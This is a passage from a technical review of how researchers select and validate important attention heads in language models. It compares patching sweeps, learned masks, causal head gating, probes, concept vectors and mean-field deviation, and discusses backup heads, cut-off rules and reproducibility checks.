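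About half of all heads end up with weights above 0.5, and most weights finish close to 0 or 1. The task may not need all 500 of those heads, because SITE has no penalty for using a head, and its optimizer, Adam, scales its steps so that a small but consistent gradient moves a weight about as fast as a large one. A weight near 1 therefore mostly shows that inserting the average helped, and is a poor measure of how much. Among heads with tiny effects, perhaps half would help slightly and half would harm slightly. This makes SITE's weights a poor ranking for choosing a short list of heads.

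Adding a penalty for active heads to the training objective can reduce the number of heads selected. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) does this with learned on-or-off gates to find heads that a model can do without. The gates start at about 0.99, so every head is active at first, and the objective also limits how much the loss can rise.

### Turning heads down

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, also start from a model that is performing its task normally. They multiply each head's output by a gate $G_{\ell j}$ between 0 and 1 and minimize

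$$\mathcal L(G)=-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)-\lambda\sum_{\ell,j}\sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell j})$$

The first term measures how badly the gated model predicts the target text $y$. In the second term, $\sigma^{-1}(G)$ is the unbounded number that a sigmoid turns into the gate. This term pushes every gate equally, towards 1 if $\lambda$ is positive and towards 0 if negative. Clipping keeps the push small, so a gate still moves the other way if its head affects the predictions enough.

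Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with $\lambda=0$. From that starting point they fit them twice more, once with pressure to keep heads ($G^+$) and once with pressure to remove them ($G^-$). The two results give each head three scores:

| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: helps with the task | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering: harms performance | low | low | $1-G^+$ |
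| Irrelevant: makes little difference | high | low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ |

For example, a head with gates of 0.95 and 0.10 has an irrelevance score of 0.86. The method needs only text for the model to predict, not corrupted prompts, so it works for tasks such as step-by-step mathematics, where matched pairs of prompts are hard to write.

Nam and colleagues checked the roles by switching heads off in order of their scores on mathematics, syntax and commonsense questions. In Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, removing facilitating heads made the right text less likely, removing interfering heads made it more likely, and removing irrelevant heads changed little. However, closing a gate zero-ablates the head, so a head that matters only for its constant output can count as facilitating.

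The roles also change considerably between fits. Ten fits on Llama-3.1-8B, differing only in their random seeds, gave these shares of facilitating heads (a score of at least 0.5):

| Task | In all ten fits | In at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Commonsense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

One fit therefore finds a set of heads that is sufficient for the task, but other sets may work as well.

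Nam and colleagues compared the gates with activation patching in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on six function-vector tasks and on abstract patterns such as ABA. The heads selected by patching had significantly higher facilitation scores than the other heads. But each head's score was its maximum over 10 or 20 fits, and most heads are facilitating in at least one fit, so a high score is weak evidence that a head matters. Nam and colleagues describe patching as precise but likely to miss heads, and gating as imprecise but unlikely to miss them.

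They also trained masks to make the model fail at a task when it is presented one way but not another. The objective is the gating loss on prompts to retain minus the loss on prompts to forget. They trained one mask on five tasks to forget written instructions and retain worked examples, then tested it on a sixth task, forming plurals. Accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%, while accuracy with examples fell only to 92%. The reverse mask reduced accuracy with examples to 0%, but accuracy with instructions also fell, to 21%. These results agree with Davidson and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of prompt rely on partly different heads, though the separation is incomplete for some tasks.

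### Heads that matter only together

Masks have an advantage over single patches when heads depend on each other. Take the AND pair from earlier, where the metric is 1 only if both heads carry their clean outputs. With SITE's weights, and treating the metric as continuous, it becomes

$$M=\alpha_A\alpha_B$$

Patching either head alone gives zero. At SITE's starting point of 0.5, the gradient for each weight is 0.5, so training raises both and finds the pair. If all the weights started at 0, both gradients would be zero and training would not find the pair.

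An OR pair helps explain why gating varies between seeds. Either head is enough to produce the behaviour, so pressure to remove heads closes one gate and leaves the other open. Small random differences determine which head looks facilitating and which looks irrelevant. Repeating the fit can reveal both, but a single fit would mislead an auditor who wanted to find every head that can produce a behaviour.

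*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) tests this advantage directly on filter heads, which attend to the items in a list that satisfy a condition. It selects three sets of 79 heads, one by attention pattern, one by patching heads individually and one with a learned mask, then patches each set as a group on the same 512 examples. The mask's set has the largest joint effect. This is good evidence for choosing a mask when the heads will be used as a group. It is less useful for judging individual heads, because training optimized the mask for the effect that the test measured.

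Fixing the number of heads may make masks more consistent. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) independently trains two masks of 32 heads each, "gate-on" and "gate-off". They share 18 heads in Qwen3-4B, 16 in Llama-3.1-8B and 18 in Gemma-3-12B, where chance would give about one. The other 14 to 16 heads in each mask differ, perhaps partly because the masks have different purposes.

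### Attention patterns

Scoring heads from forward passes requires no search for a set of heads. The standard test for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, uses a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of itself. A head's score is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token after its first occurrence. In "A B C A", an induction head at the second A would attend to B.

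Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured this score in GPT-2 small. Three well-known induction heads scored between 0.90 and 0.93. The name-mover heads that copy the answer in the indirect-object task scored between 0.35 and 0.45, so a cut-off of 0.5 would exclude them. The score is a good test for one behaviour, but a task may depend mostly on other kinds of head.

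A head's retrieval score measures how often the head attends most strongly to the word the model is copying from a relevant sentence hidden in a long text.

A related score compares keys instead of attention weights. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, pair the same passage with a relevant question and with an irrelevant one. For each key-value head, they calculate how far the keys for the answer's words move:

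$$D_{\ell h}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big\lVert k^{+}_{\ell h,i}-k^{-}_{\ell h,i}\big\rVert_2$$

They keep heads above a threshold that they tune on validation data, then edit those heads' keys to direct attention to highlighted text.

These scores identify candidate heads for a role, but they don't show that the model depends on those heads. Kadem and Zheng describe an experiment by Voita and colleagues in which heads with high attention to neighbouring words were among the least important when removed. Heads that attended to rare words had lower average attention but were essential for unusual inputs.

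### Probes on head outputs

A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as whether a statement is true, from a head's output. The experimenter runs the model once on each labelled prompt, trains a probe for every head and ranks the heads by accuracy. Nam and colleagues list the usual objections to probes: a simple one can miss information that is present, a complex one can learn accidental patterns, and even an accurate one doesn't show that the model uses the information.

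Even a linear probe can fit accidental patterns in a small dataset. If a head's output has 128 numbers, a linear probe can fit almost any random labelling of 200 examples perfectly, so accuracy on the training data is meaningless. Held-out accuracy can also mislead when there are many heads to choose from. With 100 held-out prompts and two equally common labels, guessing has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If their errors were independent, the best of 1,024 useless heads would score about 66% by luck. The experimenter should therefore confirm the chosen heads on prompts that were not used in the ranking.

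### Representing a concept and driving the answer

The main objection to all forward-pass scores is that a head may represent the task without influencing the answer. In the clearest test of this, Opiełka and colleagues looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts involved the same concept, such as antonyms, even if one prompt was an open question in French and the other was multiple choice in English.

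For each head, Opiełka and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair drawn from 1,050 prompts. They labeled each pair 1 if the prompts shared a concept and 0 if they didn't. The head's score is the rank correlation between the similarities and these labels. This takes 1,050 forward passes, compared with about 5.4 million patched passes for the AIE sweep on Llama 3.1 70B. They sum the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to get what they call a concept vector.

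The table gives the number of heads that appear near the top of both rankings, with the number expected by chance in brackets:

| Model | Shared in the top 20 | Shared in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 (0.4) | 28 (10) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 (0.1) | 6 (2) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 (0.5) | 39 (13) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1 (0.1) | 13 (2) |

The two rankings are related, since their top 100 lists share at least about three times as many heads as expected by chance. But the leading heads in each are almost entirely different, even though they lie in similar layers. Patching activations from one format into another did not identify the concept-vector heads either.

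Concept vectors do sometimes affect the answer. In the "salty" test described earlier, the prompt mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French. Adding a concept vector for antonyms raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 percentage points when the vector came from English questions, 54 when it came from French ones and 35 when it came from multiple choice. Concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples, so they can evidently strengthen a concept that is already present but cannot introduce a task as function vectors do. Adding a scaled-up vector also shows only that later layers can use the information, and the model may not normally rely on those heads.

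This strongly supports the objection, but the test is stricter than it first appears because it selects heads that represent a concept the same way across formats. A function-vector head can represent antonyms clearly within each format and still score poorly because its output also encodes the format. Heads selected by a single-format score might overlap more with those selected by patching. The test also looks for heads that represent all seven concepts, so it can miss a head that represents only one.

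The low overlap is a good reason to patch the candidates before using them to change an answer. If the goal is to find where a model represents a concept, a low AIE is not a reason to discard a head, because the head might still contribute as part of a group. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads could be a backup circuit. A mask or a group patch could test that.

### Deviation from a head's average

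Adler and colleagues compare each head with its own average behaviour on ordinary text. They estimate that average for each kind of token $s$ from the attention it usually gives to every other kind of token $t$:

$$\hat z_s=\sum_t P_{st}\,v(c_t)$$

Here $P_{st}$ is the average attention from $s$ to $t$, $c_t$ is the average residual-stream vector for $t$, and $v$ converts that vector into what the head would write. They call this approximation a mean field. Their few-shot prompts end in a colon, so a head's deviation on a task is

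$$r_{\ell j}=\underset{p\in P_t}{\text{mean}}\;a_{\ell j}(p)-\hat z_{\ell j,\,\text{colon}}$$

where $P_t$ is the set of prompts for the task. They select the ten heads with the longest vectors $r$, and the vectors themselves can serve as the parts of a function vector.

For Gemma-2-2B, they compared heads chosen by deviation with heads chosen by AIE, combining each selection with both kinds of vector. The figures are accuracy on questions without examples, after adding the summed vector:

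| Task | Heads in both top tens | AIE heads, average outputs | AIE heads, deviations | Deviation heads, average outputs | Deviation heads, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 2 | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capital city | 2–3 | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 3 | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country's language | 2 | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country's currency | 2–3 | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
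| English to French | 2 | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

Neither way of choosing heads is better on every task. Choosing by deviation works well for past tenses and translation but fails almost completely for capitals and currencies. AIE heads with deviation vectors have the highest average, 58%, compared with 38% for AIE heads with ordinary averages and 39% for deviation heads with deviation vectors. In this model, subtracting the usual output seems more useful for building a vector than for choosing heads.

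The results for GPT-J are much closer. Selecting by deviation recovered 7 of Todd and colleagues' ten heads on antonyms, 5 on capitals and 4 on past tenses, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the selections. When Adler and colleagues repeated the AIE procedure on each of these tasks, they recovered 7, 8 and 7 of the same ten. Some disagreement is therefore normal even between two patching experiments.

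As a control, they ranked heads by the length of their average output without subtracting anything. In Gemma, this ranking shared only five or six of ten heads with the deviation ranking, and accuracy on capitals was 0% at every strength they tried. Deviation-selected heads reached only 1% on capitals in the table and about 20% when Adler and colleagues inserted each vector at its own head, so accuracy had little room to fall, which weakens their claim that this result shows the subtraction is essential. In GPT-J, the control and the deviation method agreed, which suggests that subtraction makes little difference to the selection there.

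The "single forward pass" in the paper's abstract means one pass per prompt. Its appendix describes the AIE sweep on GPT-J as using 448 prompts, but 448 is the number of heads. The sweep takes 448 patched passes for each corrupted prompt, or 4,480 for ten prompts. Building the full mean field also requires a pass over about 2 million tokens of ordinary text. Patching Gemma's 208 heads on ten 50-token few-shot prompts would process only about 104,000 tokens, so the full mean field saves compute only if the experimenter reuses it for many tasks. For GPT-J, Adler and colleagues avoided most of the work of building it by averaging each head's output at 241 colons in ordinary text.

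Measuring the deviation on the task's own prompts is important. On ordinary text, four of Gemma's function-vector heads were among the 15 whose behaviour the mean field predicted best, so ranking heads by their deviation on that text would have put these four near the bottom.

### Data, compute and reproducibility

The table compares the methods for choosing heads on one task. "Labelled" means the experimenter must know the right answer or category for each prompt. The compute column excludes the compute used to test the selected heads.

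| Method | Labelled data | Compute | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIE sweep | Worked examples and answers, often 25 corrupted prompts per task | One patched pass per head and prompt | Adler and colleagues recovered 7–8 of Todd and colleagues' ten heads |
| SITE | Usually 30–50 examples | About 2,000 forward passes' worth | Accuracy varied by 0.2 points (standard deviation, three seeds) |
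| Causal head gating | Target text, but no corrupted prompts | Minutes per fit, with several fits advisable | Large differences between seeds |
| Attention patterns | None for induction; known answer positions for retrieval | One pass per prompt | No random training, but depends on the test text |
| Linear probes | A label for every prompt | One pass per prompt and a small classifier per head | Depends on the sample and the type of probe |
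| Concept similarity | A concept label for every prompt | One pass per prompt | No random training, but depends on the concepts and formats |
| Mean-field deviation | Worked examples, but no final answers | One pass per prompt and a reusable pass over ordinary text | 7–10 of ten heads shared between samples of prompts |

SITE may select different heads from run to run even though its accuracy is stable, because different sets of heads can perform equally well. Comparing the heads selected with several seeds would test this. Each run takes about as much compute as 2,000 forward passes, so ten runs would take less than one full AIE sweep of Llama-3.1-8B.

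## How many heads to keep, and how to check the choice

After ranking the heads, the experimenter has to decide how many to keep and then test those heads together, preferably on prompts not used to choose them. The ranking does not show where to stop, since the tenth head may score almost the same as the eleventh. The group test is needed because ten heads with large separate effects may have a modest effect together.

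### Where to cut the list

The simplest cut-off is a fixed number, such as Todd and colleagues' 10 heads for GPT-J. They kept about 2% of the heads in each model, but that share isn't enough everywhere. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, built function vectors from between 2 and 1,024 heads. In Mistral-v0.3 7B, the vector for naming a country's capital had little effect until it included 128 heads, an eighth of the model's total, and accuracy kept rising up to 512. Across their models, translation out of English also needed more heads than translation into English.

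Keeping a fixed share of all heads makes sense when an outside constraint determines how many can be kept. *HydraHead* limits full attention to one head in eight, or 56 of the 448 heads in its model. Only 29 heads were critical for retrieval, so the other 27 places go to heads that were not. An experimenter who used the same cut-off to list the retrieval heads would get a list nearly twice as long as it should be.

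A significance threshold keeps the heads whose effects are too large to be chance. With 208 heads and a 5% test for each, about ten useless heads would pass. To avoid this, Wessel flips the sign of each prompt pair's scores with probability one half, averages the scores for each head, and records the highest average in the model. Wessel repeats this 5,000 times and sets the cut-off at the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. In Gemma 2-2B with ten worked examples, 29 of the 208 heads passed.

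The number of significant heads depends on the number of prompts. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads and each head's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. The cut-off for significance is then about 0.14 with 200 prompts and 0.014 with 20,000. A head with an average effect of 0.05 is significant only with the larger sample, although its importance hasn't changed. The test helps exclude noise, but it does not identify the heads that matter enough to keep.

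None of these rules guarantees that the selected heads can perform the task together. The fourth option is to set a target for the group's performance and keep the fewest top-ranked heads that reach it.

### Choosing the number on separate prompts

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* uses this approach and is a good example to follow. Qwen3-VL-8B receives a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and has to output the letter inside a given shape, such as the star. The two runs in a pair differ in the order of the shapes, the shape requested and the letters used. If the source run's answer is in the third panel, a patch that transfers only that location should make the other run output the letter in its own third panel, while a patch that copies the answer itself should make it output the source's letter. The output therefore shows whether the heads carried the location or the answer.

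1. **Discovery, 200 pairs.** Patch each of the 1,152 heads alone. Rank them by how much the patch raises the logit of the expected letter relative to the original answer.
2. **Validation, 100 new pairs.** Patch the top $K$ heads together for $K$ = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. Keep the smallest $K$ that produces the expected letter in at least 80% of cases, or the best $K$ if none does.
3. **Held-out test, 500 new pairs.** Run the chosen set once. Repeat the test with random heads, replacing each selected head with an unselected one from the same layer.

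The researchers fixed the 80% rule before the validation runs. The rule gave a set of 16 heads that work out the location of the answer. On the held-out pairs, patching the outputs of these heads produced the expected letter in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads.

Discovery, the first step, takes almost all the computation. Each pair gives two cases, one in each direction, so discovery takes 460,800 patched runs. Validation takes 1,600, and the held-out test with one random set takes 2,000. Testing the selection properly therefore adds less than 1% to the runs needed for the sweep.

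The held-out pairs were useful because one set of heads passed on validation but fell short on them. When the researchers patched queries instead of outputs, eight heads reached 83.5% on the validation pairs and 81.0% on the held-out pairs. The rule also required a separate group of unpatched heads to turn its attention to the right panel at least 80% of the time. It did so 80.5% of the time on the validation pairs but only 73.3% on the held-out pairs. Some drop is normal, because the rule picks the first $K$ that passes and a set can pass partly by luck.

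The selected $K$ may not be the smallest number of heads that works. Since $K$ doubles each time, a result of 16 shows that the top 8 heads were too few but leaves 9 to 15 untested. A combination not taken from the top of the ranking might also succeed with fewer heads. Removing each selected head in turn and repeating the group patch would show which ones can be dropped individually.

The number of heads to keep can depend heavily on the ranking criterion. The eight query heads mostly transferred the requested shape, but in 8.1% of cases they transferred the location as well. The researchers then ranked heads by how much their queries moved the request minus how much they moved the location, and needed 128 heads to meet the rule. Patching those heads moved the request in 94.5% of cases and never moved the location.

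The same test can compare selections from different methods. An earlier study had used attention patterns to choose "gaze heads", which read the relevant part of an image. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* found 32 by patching, 23 of which were in the earlier study's top 100. When the researchers made the heads read the source image's contents, the 32 heads changed the answer as expected in 93.7% of cases, compared with 50.0% for the top 100. The comparison somewhat favours the 32 heads, because they were selected on the same letter-reading task used in the test.

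### Why single-head effects do not add up

Suppose the logit difference on clean prompts is 4, and an experimenter removes two heads, A and B. The result depends on how the heads are connected. In one arrangement, A contributes 3 and B contributes 0.5, but B's contribution rises to 2.5 if A is removed. In another, A finds information and B writes it to the output, and together they contribute 3.

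| | B is a backup for A | B passes on A's information |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing A | 1 | 3 |
| Loss from removing B | 0.5 | 3 |
| Sum of the two | 1.5 | 6 |
| Loss from removing both | 3.5 | 3 |

Adding up the single effects underestimates the backup pair's effect by more than half and gives twice the true effect for the chain. The ranking puts both heads in the chain far above both heads in the backup pair, although the backup pair contributes slightly more to the answer.

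Both kinds of mismatch occur in real models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how much better models predict a sequence when it repeats, then removes the five heads that attend most like induction heads. Removing them eliminates between 3.6% and 63.7% of the improvement, depending on the model. In the four models where these five heads matter on their own, they belong to larger groups that also support the behaviour. The loss from removing the five heads plus the loss from removing the rest of the group is well over the loss from removing the whole group at once.

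*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a transformer that classifies jets of particles. The losses from removing two first-layer heads separately add up to 2.244, while the loss from removing both together is 0.732. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since the heads' outputs are similar. Redundancy can't be the full explanation, because at least one of the separate losses must be 1.12 or more, which means that removing both heads does less damage than removing that one alone. Probably the remaining head pushes the model towards a wrong answer when the other is removed.

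Counting flipped predictions can make single-head and group results disagree even when heads don't interact. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies images that conflict with what a model knows, and removes heads that favour the remembered answer. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 such heads together flips many predictions, and for 85.5% of those examples no single head is enough. This would happen even if the heads' effects simply added up. If an answer leads by 3 and five heads each contribute 1, removing one head doesn't flip the prediction, but removing all five does. In PaliGemma 3B, no single head is enough for 35.3% of the flipped examples, and one head accounts for 60.3% of the group's effect, so a short list would work much better there.

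KL divergence has a similar problem because it grows roughly with the square of a small change. If two heads push the output equally far in the same direction, their joint effect is about twice the sum of their separate scores. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), divides the KL divergence from removing ten heads together by the sum of their separate values. The ratio is 0.963 for one form of sycophancy and 1.27 to 1.48 for two others. The paper interprets the higher ratios as dependence between heads, but the squaring alone could produce them. Repeating the comparison with a logit difference would help distinguish the two explanations.

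### Backup heads and counterweights

Head 6 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small is one of the backup heads for the indirect-object task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds that it adds 0.07 directly to the logit difference in the intact model and 0.21 after the main name movers are ablated, while a random comparison head stays at about 0.01. A sweep of the intact model would rank this head far down the list, but someone trying to disable the behaviour would need to include it.

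Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and backup heads are only one cause. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that part of it comes from later heads that already counteract earlier ones in the intact model. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference and a later head, responding to the first, subtracts 1. Removing the first head loses the 3 but also stops the subtraction, so the measured loss is only 2. The model appears to have repaired a third of the damage, although no other head took over the first head's function. On the indirect-object task, all seven heads that responded as the paper predicted were counteracting earlier heads in this way. The paper also cites earlier work by Rushing and Nanda that traced some self-repair to normalization and a few neurons.

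*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) shows both processes at once. It removes ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more are removed, the backup heads contribute more and the heads that suppress copying contribute less. After the tenth removal, almost no suppression is left. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads does not produce the same backup response, so the backup heads must be reacting at least partly to some other change.

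The distinction affects which heads to select. If recovery comes from counterweights, the selection was complete, but its single-head scores were too low. If it comes from backups, the selection is missing heads that can do the same job. To tell them apart, the experimenter can remove the selected heads and measure every remaining head's direct contribution again. A positive contribution that grows indicates a backup, and a negative one that shrinks indicates a counterweight.

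Repeating the whole sweep with the selected heads removed will also find backups that act through later heads. Kadem and Zheng describe a pruning experiment on a translation model that rescored all the remaining heads after each removal. That is manageable with the model's 48 heads, but removing 50 heads from Llama-3.1-8B this way would take 50 sweeps, so rescoring after every ten removals is more realistic.

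Another solution is to score heads while many others are ablated. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) ablates 75% of heads at a time for this reason. Ratios above 50% gave better rankings, meaning that fewer heads were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour. Kramár and colleagues found that small random subsets worked better, but they were estimating each component's effect in an otherwise unchanged model. Heavy ablation is a poor way to do that. It is more suitable for finding a set of heads that works without the others.

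Redundancy can also arise when information reaches the answer by another route. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, blocking the 32 gaze heads from the image leaves 88.2% of answers unchanged, because earlier tokens also carry the letter. Blocking both routes leaves only 2.6% unchanged. An experimenter who ran only the first test might have concluded that the gaze heads do nothing.

### Removing the selected heads in 17 models

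Pinier and colleagues ran the broadest removal test, ranking heads in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero at every token, removing progressively more heads, and measured accuracy on 200 multiple-choice pattern questions. For comparison, they removed the same numbers of heads in five random orders.

In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 heads with the largest patching effects, 2.4% of the total, cut accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With 800 heads removed, it was zero. The table shows the largest average loss over all 17 models, after subtracting the loss from random removal:

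| Heads ranked by | Largest extra loss | Heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching effect | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Similar outputs for the same abstract pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Similarity to human brain recordings | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Attention to repeated words | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Attention to the word that occurs once | 0.3 points at most | – |

Removing heads selected by patching effect or pattern similarity did more damage than removing random heads in all 17 models, and selecting them by brain similarity did so in 15. The patching result is stronger because Pinier and colleagues ranked those heads using gradient estimates on open-ended prompts, and the ranking remained useful when the test changed to multiple choice.

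With 800 heads removed, the model scored zero, which is below chance. An answer counted as correct only if the right word was the most likely token in the whole vocabulary. A model that still preferred one of the four options would score about 25% by guessing, so a score of zero suggests that it had stopped giving sensible answers. Removing 800 heads evidently destroys more than the ability to continue patterns. Testing the model on unrelated questions with the same heads removed would help measure the additional damage.

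The random heads came from all over the model, which weakens the comparisons for the lower-scoring rankings. A smaller experiment in Llama-3.1-70B shows how much a head's location can matter. Removing the 130 heads that attended most strongly to repeated words lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. Removing 130 heads that attended to the word occurring once, chosen from roughly the same layers, lowered it by 15 points, although removing the 800 top-ranked heads of that second type from any layer had lowered it by only 8. Removing 25 random heads with neither attention pattern, drawn from the same mix of layers as the repetition heads, lowered it by 3.8 points on average. The drop from removing the repetition heads may therefore be due mostly to the layers they are in, not to their attention to repeated words.

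Pinier and colleagues recommend controls matched by layer. These seem unlikely to erase the effect of the patching ranking, since removing so few heads had such a large effect, but they could reduce it. Matching by layer becomes difficult when the selection is large. In Pythia-2.8B, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* selects 443 of 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers. Those layers have too few other heads for a non-overlapping control. The best available control shared 222 heads with the selection and destroyed 90.5% of the gain, so we can conclude very little from it.

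### When one selection can serve several tasks

Heads that pass every test on one task may be the wrong ones for another. Park and colleagues tested this with SITE's learned weights. They first checked each selection on the task it was learned for, using Llama-3.1-8B. Patching the heads with weights above 0.5 raised average accuracy on the 57 function-vector tasks from 9.9% to 88.9%, while patching the other heads lowered it to 3.7%.

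They then kept the questions and the inserted averages the same and took the selection of heads from a different task:

| Task being tested | Its own heads | Heads from a related task | Heads from a contrasting task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the adjective among four verbs | 94.3% | 96.7% (among two verbs) | 4.8% (pick the verb among four adjectives) |
| English to French | 81.2% | 80.7% (English to German) | 34.0% (a person's instrument) |
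| English to German | 68.2% | 71.4% (English to French) | 30.4% (a person's instrument) |
| First of five words alphabetically | 84.8% | 42.4% (first of three) | 5.7% (last of five) |

One selection of heads can serve several translation tasks, but it is hard to judge from the wording alone whether tasks are similar enough to share one. Exchanging the heads selected for picking the alphabetically first of three words with those selected for five halves the accuracy, even though the two tasks sound the same. A selection becomes useless when the task asks for the last word instead of the first, even though the type of question is unchanged.

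Each selection contains about half of the model's heads, so a borrowed selection may do poorly because it lacks heads the task needs or because it includes heads whose inserted averages hurt performance. Park and colleagues' results don't distinguish between these causes. A short list of the strongest heads might transfer better. Todd and colleagues used one short list for many tasks with good results, although their averaging already favoured general heads.

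*How VLMs Plan What's Next* tested smaller sets on new requests without selecting heads again. The 16 heads that locate the answer worked in 96.9% of cases when the question named a colour instead of a shape, and in 85.8% when each panel held a three-letter word that the model had to write. The 32 gaze heads transferred less well. On the word task, they recovered the source image's word in only 1.4% of cases and just its first letter in another 15.8%. The researchers had selected these heads using single letters, and the heads could read little else. Although the two sets belong to the same mechanism, successful transfer at one stage doesn't guarantee it at the next.

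Stability within a task is easier to achieve. Wessel compared rankings for prompts with one, two, four and ten worked examples. In Qwen 3-4B, only one head at the middle stage of the circuit was in the top five every time, but four were always in the top ten. The leading heads mostly changed places. A cut-off within such a group will produce a different list each time, even if the model is using the same heads.

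### Consistent circuits that are not specific

A selection can be stable and important without being specific to its task. Li and Subramani tested for this with six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 prompts, they took the top 10% of components (heads and whole MLPs) by gradient score. They included a component in the task's circuit if it was in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts. The selections were very consistent, with the median circuit covering 88.6% of the components selected for an individual prompt.

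They then removed each circuit and measured the specificity gap:

$$\text{gap}_A=\Delta_{A}^{A}-\underset{B\neq A}{\text{mean}}\;\Delta_{A}^{B}$$

where $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by an average of 58, the gap is 2. The measured average was only 0.7 points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with relevance patching. Removing another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as removing the task's own.

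Most circuits also did more damage than random sets with the same numbers of heads and MLPs. A random control can therefore show that a selection matters to the model but not that it matters to one task in particular. Someone who wants to suppress a single behaviour also needs to test whether the selection is specific to that behaviour.

These results apply only partly to selections of heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. One of the three shared heads attended mainly to the token that starts every text, and the other two attended to relevant words regardless of the task. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 points for EAP-IG and 26.8 for relevance patching, but they varied greatly between prompts. Repeating the test with heads alone would show whether heads behave more like the MLPs that dominate these circuits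 or more like the task-dependent heads in SITE.

### Comparing selection methods

Papers use different tasks and tests, so their results are hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark as a common standard. It covers four tasks and five models, and one of its two tracks measures how well a method finds the components and connections a task depends on. Attribution methods and learned masks performed best on that track.

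*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark, with three teams and eight methods. Combining several methods notably improved circuit finding, as did regularization, which discourages needlessly complex solutions. Combining plausibly helps because methods that select very different components, as Li and Subramani's two do, probably make different errors, and averaging would cancel some of them.

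A method with a good benchmark score is worth trying, but the heads it selects still have to work in the model at hand. Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors on 11 tasks in up to 36 models from 14 families. With settings close to those of Todd and colleagues, the vectors recovered at least 90% of the accuracy of five-example prompts in only 20% of model-task combinations. Searching for the best layer, strength and number of heads raised the share to 52%. In about a quarter of combinations, even the best settings recovered less than half of the accuracy.

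The 52% is probably too high, because Da Silva and colleagues search many settings (2,048 for a model with 32 layers) and report the best result on the same 50 test questions. Choosing the setting on separate validation questions would have avoided this bias. But failed steering doesn't prove that the selected heads are wrong, because the failure may come from adding their summed outputs at a single layer. Patching the selected heads individually, all in the same run, would test the selection without depending on the choice of layer or strength.

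### Checklist for a published selection

- How did the researchers choose the number of heads, and does the result hold with half or twice as many?
- Did they rank the heads, set the cut-off and report the result on three separate sets of prompts?
- Did they patch or remove the selected heads as a group? A sum of single-head effects is not a substitute.
- Do the random controls match the selection in size and layer, with several random draws?
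- If removing the heads has little effect, did anyone score the remaining heads again to look for backups?
- How much does removing the heads harm unrelated tasks?
- How many of the same heads appear when the selection is repeated with new prompts or, for a learned mask, a new random seed?
- Are the model, task and prompt format the ones the reader cares about? If not, the group test needs repeating there, which takes far less compute than a new sweep.
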